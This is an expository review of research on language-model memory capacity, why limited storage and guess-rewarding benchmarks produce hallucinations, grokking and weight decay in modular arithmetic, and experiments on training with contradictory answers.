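A language model's facts are easier to count than its features, because researchers can invent the facts, while nobody has a complete list of the features. Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, trained models on controlled sets of facts in the form (USA, capital, Washington D.C.) and estimated how many bits of knowledge the models stored. They found a limit of about 2 bits per parameter, even when they rounded each parameter to 8 bits. At that rate, a model with 7 billion parameters can store 14 billion bits, which they estimate is more than English Wikipedia and textbooks contain together.

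Other estimates are of the same order. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) cites a study that had GPT-style models memorise data until they could hold no more, which gave a figure of 3.6 bits per parameter. It also cites an estimate that memorising all of Wikidata, a public database of facts, would take about 1 trillion parameters and 100 passes through the data.

How much knowledge a network of a given size stores also depends on its training. Allen-Zhu and Li found that models stored significantly more knowledge when each training document began with the name of its website, such as wikipedia.org.

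### What a Bloom filter saves

A memory too small for all its facts can still avoid forgetting any of them. In 1970 Burton Bloom published a way of storing a set that takes much less space than a full list but makes occasional mistakes. A Bloom filter is a row of bits that all start at 0. To add an item, the computer runs it through several hash functions, which are formulas that turn any text into a seemingly random position in the row, and sets the bits at those positions to 1. To check an item, it looks at that item's positions. If any bit there is 0, the item was never added. If all are 1, the filter accepts the item, but other items may have set those bits. So a Bloom filter never rejects an item it has stored, but it accepts some it hasn't, which are called false positives.

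Suppose there are 2⁴⁰ plausible claims (about a trillion), of which 2²⁰ (about a million) are true. An exact record takes about 21.4 bits per fact, because it must distinguish the set of true claims from every other set of that size. A record that can accept a fraction ε of false claims as true needs at least log₂(1/ε) bits per fact, so each additional bit halves the false-positive rate at this minimum. For ε = 1%, the minimum is 6.6 bits, less than a third of what the exact record needs. A Bloom filter, a practical version of such a record, needs about 9.6. At 2 bits per parameter, the exact record would fill about 11 million parameters, and the smallest possible record with a 1% false-positive rate would fill about 3.5 million.

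One per cent of roughly a trillion claims is about 11 billion, or roughly ten thousand false claims for every true one. How much this matters depends on which claims people ask about.

The filter would also accept contradictory facts. Suppose the facts are birthdays, with one true date and 364 false ones for each person. At a false-positive rate of 1%, the filter would accept the true date and an average of 3.6 false ones per person. For 97% of people, it would accept at least two different birthdays. Storing a single date for each person avoids these contradictions but takes log₂ 365 ≈ 8.5 bits per person, about 2 more than the filter's 6.6.

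### When inventing facts is the best use of memory

A language model can express degrees of confidence, whereas a Bloom filter only accepts or rejects. One might expect a model that is short of memory to give uncertain claims middling scores. Guo and Li (2026), in *Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality*, proved that under certain assumptions this would waste memory. ("Hallucination" is the usual word for a plausible falsehood that a model presents as fact.)

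They assume that the facts are random, so that no fact can help the model infer another, and that the model meets all of them in training. Anything that isn't one of these facts counts as false. The model stores some number of bits about the facts and then gives each claim a score between 0 and 1, its estimate of the probability that the claim is true. Their main theorem covers the limit in which the number of facts grows without bound while their share of all plausible claims shrinks to zero. The minimum memory per fact is then the smallest possible value, within the permitted error, of

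KL(K‖N) = Σ K(x) log₂(K(x)/N(x))

where K(x) is the share of facts that get score x and N(x) is the share of false claims that get it. This quantity, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero when facts and false claims get the same mix of scores, and it grows as the two mixes become easier to tell apart.

Guo and Li then measured error with the logarithmic loss common in training, which is −ln x for a fact and −ln(1 − x) for a false claim, where x is the score. Only one pattern of scores uses the least memory. Every fact gets the same score, some fraction q of the false claims also gets that score, and the rest get 0. This takes log₂(1/q) bits per fact, so at 2 bits a quarter of false claims score the same as facts, and at 6.6 bits 1% do.

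This is because the model uses memory to separate facts from false claims. Giving a false claim the same score as the facts saves that memory. If the model gives the claim a middling score that no fact has, it has already separated the claim from the facts, so it can avoid the loss by scoring the claim 0 instead. No cut-off applied afterwards can therefore remove the invented facts without removing the real ones.

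A shortage of memory explains why some false claims look like facts, but their high shared score comes from how much the loss weighs facts relative to false claims. If the total weight on facts is w times the total weight on false claims, the best shared score is w/(w + q). With equal total weights and 2 bits per fact, it is 0.8. This score is well calibrated for a test in which half of the claims are true, because four out of five claims that receive it are facts. If only 1% of the claims are true, fewer than 4% of those with a score of 0.8 are facts. If the loss counted each of the trillion claims equally, w would be about one in a million, and with q = 1% the best score would be around 0.0001.

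A model that only has to accept or reject claims can also forget some facts. With 6.6 bits per fact, it can remember every fact and accept 1% of false claims. By Guo and Li's formula for this case, forgetting a tenth of the facts would cut the false-positive rate to 0.4% with the same memory, and forgetting half would cut it to 0.0025%. So a model with modest memory doesn't have to invent many facts if its designers are willing to lose some real ones. Removing false positives completely would take 21.4 bits per fact in the example with a million facts. Guo and Li emphasise that it would take unlimited memory, which is true in the limit where facts are infinitely rare.

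### Testing the theorem on small networks

For their main experiment, Guo and Li drew 15,145 random strings of 15 letters and called them facts. All other strings counted as false. They trained small transformers (the type of network behind most language models), with 8,767 to 33,085 parameters, to tell the two apart. In every case, some false strings scored as high as the facts, most clearly when the facts' scores were close together. Putting more weight on facts made the networks recall more of them but also accept more false strings.

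The networks' scores separated facts from false strings using about 12% more information than the theoretical minimum for the same losses, and storage came to about 2 bits per parameter, which agrees with Allen-Zhu and Li. In further runs the excess stayed below 20% when facts made up 3% of all claims and rose to at least 40% when they made up 30%. (The paper gives the share in the main experiment as about 0.3%, which can't be right for 15-letter strings. It would be about one in 10¹⁷.)

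They also adapted Qwen3.5-2B, a language model with 2 billion parameters, by training a small set of added parameters and leaving the rest fixed. In some runs the facts were 10,000 random 13-digit numbers, and in others they were 10,000 real ISBNs, the numbers that identify books. The false ISBNs had real prefixes and valid check digits. The excess was between 14% and 22% in all twelve runs. The model's earlier training made it learn faster but didn't noticeably improve the trade-off between memory and error.

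These are good tests of the predicted pattern of scores, but the task is quite different from what a chatbot does. The networks had labelled examples of false claims and only had to output a score, while a chatbot has to write an answer, and most of its training text has no such labels. The results also don't show that the networks used their parameters as efficiently as possible. The adapted model stored only 0.17 to 0.27 bits per added parameter, about a tenth as much as the networks trained from scratch.

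Guo and Li argue that even models with billions of parameters have little room for rare facts, because they first learn grammar and other regular patterns, which reduce the training loss most. They cite an experiment by Pan and colleagues with 400,000 artificial personal profiles. When asked about people who appeared only four times in training, a model with 7.2 million parameters invented nearly all its answers, while one with 253 million answered about 40% correctly.

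Only the smaller model seems to have lacked capacity. At 2 bits per parameter, it had room for 36 bits per profile. The larger model had room for over 1,200, which should be plenty for a few personal details. Its failures probably have more to do with how rarely those people appeared.

### Facts that training never supplied

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, asked DeepSeek-V3, a model with about 600 billion parameters, for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January. These answers are inconsistent, and all three are wrong, since his birthday is in autumn. A bigger memory can't fix this if the date never appeared in the training text.

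Their explanation starts from a simpler task, which is to judge whether a given text is valid. Imagine a test in which half the texts are valid and the other half are random errors. Any language model can take this test, because it assigns a probability to every text. If there are |E| possible errors, the rule is to call a text valid when its probability is above 1/|E|. Kalai and colleagues proved that

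error rate when writing ≥ 2 × (error rate on the test) − |V|/|E| − δ

where |V| is the number of valid texts. The last term, δ, measures poor calibration. It compares the total probability that the model and the training data give to the texts that the rule calls valid. Pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict a large body of text, tends to make δ small, because otherwise a simple rescaling of the probabilities would reduce the loss. The formula means that a well-calibrated model can't write reliably about matters on which it can't tell valid texts from errors. For birthdays it has never seen, it has to do badly on the test, and there are 364 wrong dates for every right one.

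The share of facts that appear exactly once in the training data gives an estimate of how often this happens. The idea goes back to Alan Turing. If many items in a sample appear only once, there are probably many more that don't appear at all. If 20% of birthday facts appear once, a model fresh from pretraining should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. With 100 million training examples, the theorem's correction terms lower this to 18%, minus δ. Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, proved an earlier version that didn't cover questions or the answer "I don't know".

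The theorem about facts seen once holds for any training algorithm, whatever the size of the network. Their account covers capacity separately, under "poor models". For example, a trigram model, a type common in the 1980s and 1990s, predicts each word from only the two words before it. It has to complete "She lost it and was completely out of" with "her mind" and "He lost it and was completely out of" with "his mind". Its only input in both cases is "out of", so it must be wrong at least half the time. This proves the optimum claim for a very small context memory, since even the best trigram model gives wrong outputs.

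Some errors that look like missing knowledge have other causes. When asked how many Ds there are in DEEPSEEK, DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in ten trials. The model receives the word as the tokens D, EEP, SEE and K instead of single letters. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model from the same company, spelled the word out in its chain of thought and correctly counted one. V3 probably failed because it didn't take these extra steps, though the two models also differ in their training.

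### Rewards for guessing

After pretraining, developers train models further, partly to stop them from inventing facts. Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual tests undermine this by rewarding guesses. If a right answer earns 1 point and both a wrong answer and "I don't know" earn 0, a guess can only raise the score. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined graded this way. The tenth gave partial credit for admitting uncertainty, though possibly less than for a fair answer with invented facts.

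They propose stating a confidence target t in each question and deducting t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. For a target of 90%, the penalty is 9 points. A correct answer earns 1 point and "I don't know" earns 0. A model that is 90% sure can then expect 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 9 = 0 points from answering, so it should answer only if it is more than 90% sure.

OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a post about the paper, compares two of the company's smaller reasoning models on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. The older model, o4-mini, answered 24% correctly and 75% wrongly, and declined to answer 1%. The newer model, gpt-5-thinking-mini, answered 22% correctly and 26% wrongly, and declined 52%. By accuracy alone, o4-mini is slightly better. If each correct answer added a point and each wrong answer subtracted one, o4-mini would score −51 per hundred questions and gpt-5-thinking-mini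 −4. The models differ in other ways too, but a difference in storage is unlikely to explain the gap in error rates, because both answered about the same number of questions correctly.

This fits the calculation about forgetting. A model can avoid most invented facts without more memory if it gives up some correct answers, and the scoring determines whether the trade is worthwhile.

### What it takes to know one's limits

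OpenAI also argues that it can be easier for a model to recognise that it lacks an answer than to produce a correct one. A small model that has learned no Māori can answer "I don't know" to any question in Māori, while a model that has learned a little has to estimate how likely its answers are to be correct. According to the post, being calibrated takes much less computation than being accurate.

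That is convincing for Māori but less so for birthdays. A table called a retrieval structure can store the birthdays of a million people in little more than the 8.5 bits per person that the dates themselves require. It saves space by not recording whose birthdays it holds, so it returns a date even for people who aren't in the table. Detecting 99% of those people requires a filter as well, which adds at least 6.6 bits per person stored, more than three-quarters of the space the dates require.

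A single rule covers all questions in Māori, because the language is easy to recognise and the model can't answer any of them. But a person's name doesn't reliably show whether their birthday was in the training data. A model could decline to answer about anyone who seems obscure, which takes little memory, but it would then withhold some birthdays it has stored. Unless the questions a model can't answer follow a simple pattern, abstaining from them means either using more memory or giving up some correct answers.

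### Inevitable but negligible

Some researchers have claimed that hallucinations can't be eliminated. In 2024 Xu and colleagues proved that, for some possible set of right answers, every language model is wrong on infinitely many inputs. The proof uses a diagonal argument, which goes through the possible models in turn and defines the right answers so that each model gets something wrong. The proof doesn't depend on a model's size or training data.

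Suzuki, He and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*, accept this result but show that it has little practical importance, because infinitely many inputs can have a tiny total probability. If someone tosses a coin until it lands heads, for example, infinitely many outcomes involve more than 30 tosses, but their total probability is less than one in a billion. Suzuki and colleagues prove that the probability of a hallucination can be made as close to zero as desired, given enough good training data, a suitable algorithm, and some knowledge of how long the inputs tend to be.

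Their result doesn't help a model short of memory. They define a language model as any function a computer could calculate with unlimited time and storage. They also assume nothing about how the right answers are related, so a model can't use a pattern to fill gaps in its data. With 26 letters and a space, there are about 10¹⁴³ possible inputs of 100 characters, and no real network could store a separate answer for each.

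In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai and colleagues give a simpler argument that hallucinations are not inevitable. A program never hallucinates if it answers only from a calculator and a fixed database and replies "I don't know" to everything else. By their theorem, such a program must be badly calibrated as a model of language, but that is no drawback for a user who wants facts. In a talk of the same title, co-author Santosh Vempala said post-training could in principle reduce hallucinations to zero.

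### What more memory would change

Guo and Li argue that a model that can search external documents is no longer limited by its own memory, so search would solve the problem of invented facts if limited capacity were the only cause. Kalai and colleagues answer that a search sometimes finds nothing useful, and common grading methods then still reward a guess. Search also doesn't help a model count letters.

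More importantly for consistency, the capacity argument is about facts with no pattern, so it leaves out the logical relations between facts. It can explain why a model accepts two birthdays for the same person, but not why a model answers a question correctly and then gets its double negation wrong. A general rule about negation takes very little storage and applies to every fact the model has stored.

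This work gives the optimum claim its best support so far. Guo and Li's theorem and the trigram example both prove that the best solution within a memory limit gives some wrong outputs. The theorem assumes that the facts are random and that the loss doesn't penalise contradictions separately. Support for the shortage claim is less direct. In theory, each extra bit per fact halves the share of false claims that pass for facts, but the experiments measured errors and didn't test how consistency changes as networks grow. The grading argument explains why a model guesses instead of admitting ignorance. Guessing doesn't require the model to leave any processing unused, so the argument doesn't support the selection claim.

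## Modular addition: when a rule costs less than a table

Guo and Li's facts were random strings, so their networks could only store them one by one. Much of what a language model learns is more regular. If one rule produces thousands of answers, storing the rule may take fewer bits than storing the answers, and answers that come from the same rule are also consistent with each other. So a network that is short of memory might become more consistent. The cleanest tests of this idea use modular addition, in which numbers wrap around like the hours on a clock.

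### Counting the bits

In addition modulo 113, the numbers run from 0 to 112 and then start again at 0, so 60 + 70 gives 17 instead of 130. There are 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible sums. Each has one of 113 answers, which takes log₂ 113 ≈ 6.82 bits to record, so a table of all the answers takes about 87,000 bits. The formula "(a + b) % 113" gives the same answers in 13 characters, or about 100 bits, provided there is already a computer that can run it.

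The minimum description length principle turns this comparison into a general method for choosing between explanations of some data. The best explanation is the one with the smallest total

L(M) + L(D|M)

where L(M) is the number of bits needed to state the model M, and L(D|M) is the number needed to state the data D to someone who already has M. If the formula gets every sum right, L(D|M) is zero. If someone replaced 100 of the answers with random numbers, a list of these exceptions would add about 1,500 bits, and the formula plus the list would still be far shorter than the table. The saving depends on there being a pattern. Grünwald, in *A Tutorial Introduction to the Minimum Description Length Principle*, compares two sequences of 10,000 bits. One repeats 0001 and needs only a one-line program. The other comes from coin tosses, and almost certainly no program much shorter than the sequence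 itself can print it.

A rule takes a fixed number of bits, while a table grows with the number of answers it stores. A rule of R bits is smaller than a table of n answers once n is greater than R/6.82. For example, a rule of 10,000 bits is smaller than a table with more than about 1,470 answers.

R is hard to work out for a neural network. Grünwald warns that the same hypothesis can be long in one code and short in another, and that no program can find the shortest description of every data set. For networks, *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning* (2025) points out that the description length depends on which parameter settings one assumes likely in advance. Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Does Compression Imply Generalization?*, avoid this choice by counting bits during learning. They train a network on part of the data, count the bits needed to correct its predictions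 for the next part, add that part to the training data, and repeat. Then they subtract the bits that the finished network still needs. A network that guessed blindly for 2,000 sums and then found the rule would score about 13,600 bits, and one that only memorised would score 87,000. In tests on two standard image collections, this score had a correlation of at least 0.9 with how much worse the networks did on new images than on training images. Yang, Shi and colleagues add that researchers still dispute whether a preference for simple explanations accounts for the success of very large networks.

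### Learning long after the training data are memorised

In *Grokking* (2022), Power, Burda and colleagues trained small transformers to fill in missing entries in tables of arithmetic. They gave the network each number as an arbitrary symbol, without indicating that 6 comes after 5. In their best-known run, on division modulo 97, the network trained on half the table and got nearly all of that half right within 1,000 steps. It barely improved on the other half until step 100,000, and took close to a million steps to get nearly all of it right. They called this delayed improvement grokking.

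Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, worked out what such a network had learned. They trained a one-layer transformer on 30% of the sums modulo 113. It soon got all of these right, but its accuracy on the remaining sums stayed low until about 10,000 passes through the training data, then rose to nearly 100%.

Before that jump, the network probably contradicted itself often. When the training set is a random 30% of the sums, it includes only one order for 42% of pairs of different numbers, such as 60 + 70 but not 70 + 60. A network that had only memorised the training sums would get one order right and nearly always get the other wrong, unless it had learned that order doesn't matter. The studies of grokking don't count these conflicts, so this section uses accuracy on unseen sums as a proxy for consistency.

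### Addition on a circle

The network that Nanda and colleagues took apart does addition by rotation. For a whole number k, called a frequency, it proceeds in three steps:

1. It turns a and b into the angles 2πka/113 and 2πkb/113, and represents each by its sine and cosine.
2. It combines them into the sine and cosine of the angle for a + b, using identities such as cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y.
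3. For each possible answer c, it calculates cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113), which is 1 when c is correct and lower when it isn't.

Adding 113 to a number turns its angle through a whole number of full circles, so the wrap-around takes care of itself.

A single frequency separates the answers poorly. With k = 14, an answer that is 8 too high scores 0.998, almost as much as the correct one. The network added up the scores from five frequencies (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52). If all five count equally, the correct answer gets 5 and the answer that is 8 too high gets only 1.4. When Nanda and colleagues deleted these five frequencies, accuracy fell to chance, and when they deleted all the others instead, performance improved slightly.

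This method makes the answers consistent automatically, since 60 + 70, 70 + 60 and 65 + 65 all lead to the same angle. The network built up the rotation method gradually while its memorised answers were still interfering, and accuracy jumped only when training removed them.

### Why a table gets expensive

The network had more than enough capacity to store the full table. Its dimensions imply about 227,000 parameters, which at Allen-Zhu and Li's figure of 2 bits per parameter could hold more than five times the table's 87,000 bits. So something other than a lack of capacity must have favoured the rule.

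Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, argue that it was weight decay, a common training method that keeps shrinking the parameters. It amounts to adding a penalty to the loss:

total loss = cross-entropy + α · ½‖θ‖²

Here ‖θ‖ is the parameter norm, the square root of the sum of the squared parameters, and α sets the strength of the penalty. This expression has the same form as L(s) + λR(s), with half the squared norm as the scarce resource.

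A network with perfect training accuracy can still reduce its cross-entropy by becoming more confident. This requires larger logits, the raw scores that the network converts into probabilities, and larger logits usually require larger parameters. Varma and colleagues call a circuit (a mechanism inside the network) efficient if it produces large logits from a small parameter norm. If the rule is more efficient than the table, moving parameter norm from the table to the rule lowers the total loss. Accuracy on new examples improves only after a delay because the network learns the table faster than the rule. In a hand-built simulation, this accuracy never improved when the rule was less efficient than the table, and it improved without delay when the network learned both equally fast.

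Each new training example makes the table less efficient, because the table has to change to include it, while the rule already covers it. There should therefore be a critical data size below which the table is more efficient and above which the rule is. The strength of the penalty shouldn't affect this threshold, since a stronger penalty penalizes both options more.

Varma and colleagues tested how efficiency changes with the amount of data by training some networks on random answers, which follow no rule, and others on enough sums that they relied almost entirely on the rotation method. To produce logits of a given size, the memorising networks needed a larger norm as the data grew, but the rule-following ones didn't. Results varied a lot between runs, though, and some memorising networks were more efficient than some rule-following ones.

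### Making a network give up a rule

The critical data size also implies that a network should lose a rule it has already learned if its training data shrink enough. Varma and colleagues trained networks on all 12,769 sums, then continued training on small subsets. When the subset was small enough, accuracy on the other sums collapsed, in some cases to almost zero, while accuracy on the subset stayed perfect. They call this ungrokking. The change was sharp and happened at almost the same data size whatever the strength of the weight decay. The subsets contained no new examples, so this differs from the common case in which networks forget old skills while training on new material. Ungrokking also occurred on nine other tasks.

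Near the critical size, the table and the rule should be about equally efficient, so a network might end up with a mixture. In 200 runs trained on between 1,500 and 2,050 sums, at least six ended with middling accuracy on unseen sums after a long delay. Varma and colleagues call this rare result semi-grokking. The theory allowed for it but didn't require it.

The threshold differed between these experiments. Networks that started with the rule were about 70% accurate on unseen sums when they had 800 to 1,000 training sums, while one that started from scratch needed about 2,000. Varma and colleagues conclude that the idea of a single critical dataset size is too simple, because the starting point affects which circuits training finds. Weight decay penalises parameter norm rather than bits, so these results can only be roughly related to description length. If it did penalise bits, a threshold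 of 800 to 1,000 sums would mean that the rule takes about 5,500 to 6,800 bits.

### When the data no longer fit

A network can also run out of capacity. In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) measured this limit by training transformers on random sequences of 64 tokens from a vocabulary of 2,048. Each token carries 11 bits, so each sequence contains 704 bits, with no pattern to learn. They measured memorisation as how many fewer bits were needed to reconstruct the sequences with the trained model than without it. As the data set grew, the amount memorised rose and then levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter. A model with 6.86 million parameters stopped at about 25 million bits, enough for about 36,000 sequences.

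Training with 32-bit instead of 16-bit numbers raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per parameter, so most of the extra precision wasn't used for storage. These figures are lower bounds, since better training might store more, and they depend on the training conditions. *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?* (2026) notes that Allen-Zhu and Li's figure of 2 bits per parameter required 1,000 exposures to each fact, and that it fell to 1 bit with 100 exposures.

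Morris and colleagues then trained models on web text, which does have patterns. While the text fitted within a model's capacity, the model memorised details of individual passages. Once the text exceeded the capacity, the model retained less about each passage and predicted new text better. They offer as "one theory" that a full model has to share information between examples, which leads it to general patterns. That is the description-length argument applied to a hard limit. The timing fits, but they didn't look inside the models to see whether sharing was the cause. (They call this change grokking too, although it depends on the amount of data instead of the length of training.)

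Song and Ye (2026), in *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, applied the capacity measurement to modular arithmetic. They trained two-layer transformers of many sizes on half of a division table. The smallest networks learned neither the training half nor the held-out half. Somewhat larger ones learned the rule with no delay, and only still larger ones memorised first and generalised later. Lack of room to memorise the table cannot be the whole explanation, because some networks with plenty of room also learned the rule with no delay.

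Song and Ye attribute the delay to larger networks memorising faster, until at some size memorising becomes faster than learning the rule. To predict that size, they timed how long networks took to learn random answers and real division. Across ten prime numbers, the predicted and observed sizes had a rank correlation of 0.988, though the delay began in networks about a third smaller than predicted.

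At Song and Ye's estimate of 0.785 bits per parameter, storing the training half of the addition table would take slightly more parameters than the smallest successful networks had. For modulo 113, it would take about 55,000. So a rule that can be written as a formula in about 100 bits may take tens of thousands of parameters in a trained network, although some of these may be needed only to find the rule. Larger networks also grok modular addition with less training data, according to *Unified View of Grokking, Double Descent and Emergent Abilities* (2024), so cutting parameters isn't a reliable way to get a network to adopt a rule.

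### Grokking without weight decay

The most serious problem for the efficiency account is that grokking can happen without weight decay. The million-step run that made grokking famous used none. But weight decay does help. In Power and colleagues' tests on combining permutations of five objects, it more than halved the data needed compared with most other methods. Nanda and colleagues saw no grokking in their runs without weight decay or a similar penalty.

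*Two Speeds of Learning* (2026) cites an experiment by Kumar and colleagues in which a network grokked modular addition without weight decay while its parameter norm increased, although under the efficiency account the norm should fall. In *When Data Falls Short*, Singh, Belilovsky and Aljundi (2025) report grokking with a rising norm and no weight decay, even with too little data for ordinary training to succeed. They say this rules out weight decay and falling norms as primary explanations. But their networks learned from the output probabilities of another network that had already grokked a related task. With neither this help nor weight decay, their networks didn't grok within 15,000 steps. The experiment therefore shows that a network can learn a rule from another network without weight decay, but it is weaker evidence about how a network finds a rule on its own.

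*Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability* (2025) argues instead that weight decay helps mainly by keeping the logits small enough to avoid rounding errors. A network that has memorised its training data can keep lowering its loss just by scaling up its logits. Eventually the computer rounds the probability of the correct answer to exactly 1, the loss becomes zero, and learning stops. If so, the scarce resource would be numerical precision, and a network that ran out of it would be stuck with its memorised table.

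Grokking also occurs outside neural networks. Miller, O'Neill and Bui (2023), in *Grokking Beyond Neural Networks*, found it in linear regression and other statistical methods, and suggest that it may occur wherever both error and complexity guide the search for a solution.

Varma and colleagues accept that their account is incomplete. They suspect that gradient descent, the usual training algorithm, slightly favors efficient circuits even without weight decay, which would explain why grokking is still possible without it, but slower. That may be right, but the rising norm that Kumar and colleagues observed is hard to reconcile with any account in which networks adopt the rule because it needs less norm. The ungrokking results are harder to explain without appealing to efficiency, because those networks had learned the rule and lost it when the training data was reduced.

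### Rules that training doesn't find

For birthdays and other arbitrary facts, no rule is shorter than the table, so none of this helps. Even when a short rule exists, a network may not find it. Power and colleagues tried x³ + xy² + y modulo 97, which is easy to write down, but their networks failed to generalise even when trained on 95% of the table. They had effectively memorised the training examples. *Grokking modular arithmetic* (2023) sorts such functions into those that networks learn easily, those that take a lot of data and training, and those that the networks tried so far can't learn at all. A rule saves a network space only if it is short and training can find it, and a false rule can be just as short as a true one.

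Language is also less tidy than modular addition. The sharp switch in these experiments depends on one efficient rule and one inefficient table, with nothing in between. Varma and colleagues expect a language model to contain many circuits, for spelling, grammar, arithmetic and so on, that differ widely in efficiency and in how fast the model learns them. The model could then use a rule for some of its knowledge while keeping other knowledge in something like a table, and the two could conflict.

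These experiments count against a simple version of the shortage claim. Penalising large parameters can push a network towards a consistent rule if it has enough examples, although a network that is too small learns nothing useful. Ungrokking gives the optimum claim some support. When networks that already had the rule were trained further on a small enough subset of the sums, they moved to a solution that was wrong on most other sums, so training can't simply have failed to find the rule. But that solution was better only by the training loss, which counted none of the sums outside the subset. The selection claim doesn't apply to these networks, because they use one forward pass for every sum and can't stop early.

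## Training on contradictory answers

In the modular addition experiments, every sum in the training data had one answer, so the network only had to learn either a rule or a table of answers. Text from the web can contain several answers to the same question, some of them wrong, and a network trained to predict it has to divide its probability among them. If training favours whatever takes fewer bits to describe, it should favour the correct answers when the wrong ones follow no pattern. But if the wrong answers follow a short rule of their own, the correct ones would have no advantage.

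Krestnikov's *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* (2026) tested this idea on networks trained from scratch. It is a single-author preprint, and no one seems to have replicated it independently yet. Later versions withdraw some of the original claims because of a mistake that is easy to make elsewhere.

### Random errors and a false rule

Krestnikov's main corpus has 5,000 problems in arithmetic, factoring, equation solving and differentiation. Each problem appears once with a correct worked solution and once with a wrong one. For example, a problem might be to simplify 3(2x + 5) − 4x, for which the correct answer is 2x + 15.

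One version of the corpus has random errors. A plausible slip in one step leads to an answer such as 2x + 11, and the next problem has an unrelated slip. The other version has what Krestnikov calls coherent errors, where the same false rule produces the wrong answer to every problem of a given type. If the rule is a(b + c) = ab + c, the wrong answer here is 2x + 5.

"Coherent" has a weaker meaning here than in the earlier discussion of beliefs. The experiment requires only that a network can work out the wrong answer from the problem. The false rule still contradicts itself, since it makes 2(3 + 5) equal to 11 and 2(5 + 3) equal to 13.

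### Why pairwise comparison favours the truth

Early versions of the paper relied on pair accuracy, the share of problems on which the network assigns a higher probability to the correct solution than to one wrong solution. When the errors were random, pair accuracy rose from 65% in networks with 3.5 million parameters to 85% in networks with 86 million. When the errors were coherent, it stayed close to 50%. Larger networks seemed to be better at picking out the truth, as long as the errors were unsystematic.

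However, a network can score well on this test by reproducing how often each solution appears in its training data. Suppose that half of the solutions are correct and the rest are spread evenly over N possible errors. A network that has learned these proportions, but can't predict which error a problem will have, gives the correct solution a probability of 1/2 and each error 1/(2N). With five possible errors, each has a probability of 10%. The correct solution is then more probable than any single error, so pair accuracy is 100%, although the errors together are as probable as the correct solution. With only one possible error, the two solutions are equally probable.

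The fix is to count all the errors. Krestnikov listed the possible wrong solutions e₁, …, e_N to each problem and calculated the aggregate share:

share = P(correct) / (P(correct) + P(e₁) + … + P(e_N))

This share is 50% for any N if the network copies the frequencies in its training data. A higher share means that the network gives the correct solution more probability than copying those frequencies would.

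The two measures give very different results for networks trained on random errors. The pair accuracies here differ from the earlier ones because they come from a repeat of the experiment with more training runs.

| Parameters | Pair accuracy | Aggregate share |
|---|---|---|
| 3.5 million | 71.7% | 18.6% |
| 12 million | 84.1% | 31.6% |
| 26 million | 89.2% | 44.1% |
| 86 million | 87.4% | 59.0% |

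The largest network favours the correct solution, but by 9 points instead of 37. On a second corpus, where each problem appears once with either a correct or a wrong solution, the correct solution's share was 59.4% at the same size. When the errors followed one false rule, the share on the main corpus was between 43.5% and 48.8%. Length explains some of that shortfall, because the false solutions were about half a token shorter on average and networks tend to assign more probability to shorter text. Among solutions of equal length, the share was close to even, at 46.7% to 49.3%.

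### What the small networks can't tell us

The smallest network almost certainly doesn't strongly favour wrong answers, although the table seems to show that it does. We should expect a share of 50% from a network that has no preference and can do the algebra. A network that hasn't learned the algebra spreads its probability over many plausible-looking solutions, most of which are wrong.

Krestnikov checked for this by training networks on a corpus with no wrong solutions, then measuring how much probability they assigned to the correct solution to each problem rather than to 18 possible errors. The correct solution's share was 99.7% for the 86-million-parameter network but only 64.1% for the 3.5-million-parameter network, whose two training runs differed by almost nine points. In the smaller network, the errors received more than a third of the probability, an average of 2% each.

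The paper therefore claims a preference only at 86 million parameters and reports none at 3.5 to 26 million on the main corpus. That isn't evidence that small networks lack the preference. The measure is biased downwards at those sizes, and nobody can say by exactly how much, since a network trained on errors may leak more probability to them than one that never saw any. (On the second corpus the share was already 57.6% at 12 million parameters, so the threshold also depends on the data.)

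One weakness of the 86-million result is that the main-corpus figure comes from problems the network had trained on. When Krestnikov later tested networks on about 2,500 problems kept out of training, the share at 86 million parameters was 45.5%. It was clearly above 50% only in the networks with 418 and 474 million parameters (56.8% and 54.9%). Those two also used a newer design, Qwen3, while the smaller ones followed OpenAI's GPT-2 from 2019. A GPT-2-style network with 413 million parameters scored 52.3% in one run and 50.1% in the other, so size may not explain the difference.

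### Two failed tests of the compression account

According to the compression account, wrong answers lose because they take many bits to describe. If so, they should lose by more when describing them takes more bits. This prediction is more specific than that random errors lose, and Krestnikov tested it twice.

In one experiment, networks with 3.5 million parameters were trained on corpora with 1, 2, 3, 5 or 10 false rules for each type of problem. Each rule is short, but a random draw decides which one applies to a given problem. With N false rules, describing the wrong answers therefore takes an extra log₂ N bits per problem, or 1 bit for two rules and 3.3 bits for ten. Pair accuracy rose from 47% with one rule to 78% with two and 88% with ten. The first version presented this as the clearest evidence for the theory, because adding a second false rule seemed enough to restore the preference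 for truth.

But copying frequencies would produce much the same jump, because a second rule halves the probability of each false solution. The aggregate share shows no jump, at 47.9% with one rule, 47.8% with two and 38.7% with ten.

These were the smallest networks, so the bias may explain the decline to 38.7%. The other experiment's results are harder to explain that way, because it included networks of 86 million parameters, where the bias is only 0.3 points. It used four corpora whose errors have increasingly long descriptions, starting from a single false rule. The theory predicted that the correct solution's share would rise across them, but for these networks it was 55.6%, 51.9%, 52.6% and 51.3%, in that order. The corpus with a single false rule is also an exception to the main finding, because the correct solution's share there was above 50% at every network size.

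Krestnikov now reports both experiments as negative results and has withdrawn the claim that a second false rule restores the preference. He still offers compression as an interpretation of the difference between random and coherent errors, but says that the experiments don't measure it. A smaller piece of evidence for compression also weakened. Pair accuracy tended to be higher in conditions where the program gzip compressed the wrong solutions less well than the correct ones, but this relationship reversed for the corpora with several rules when Krestnikov used the aggregate share.

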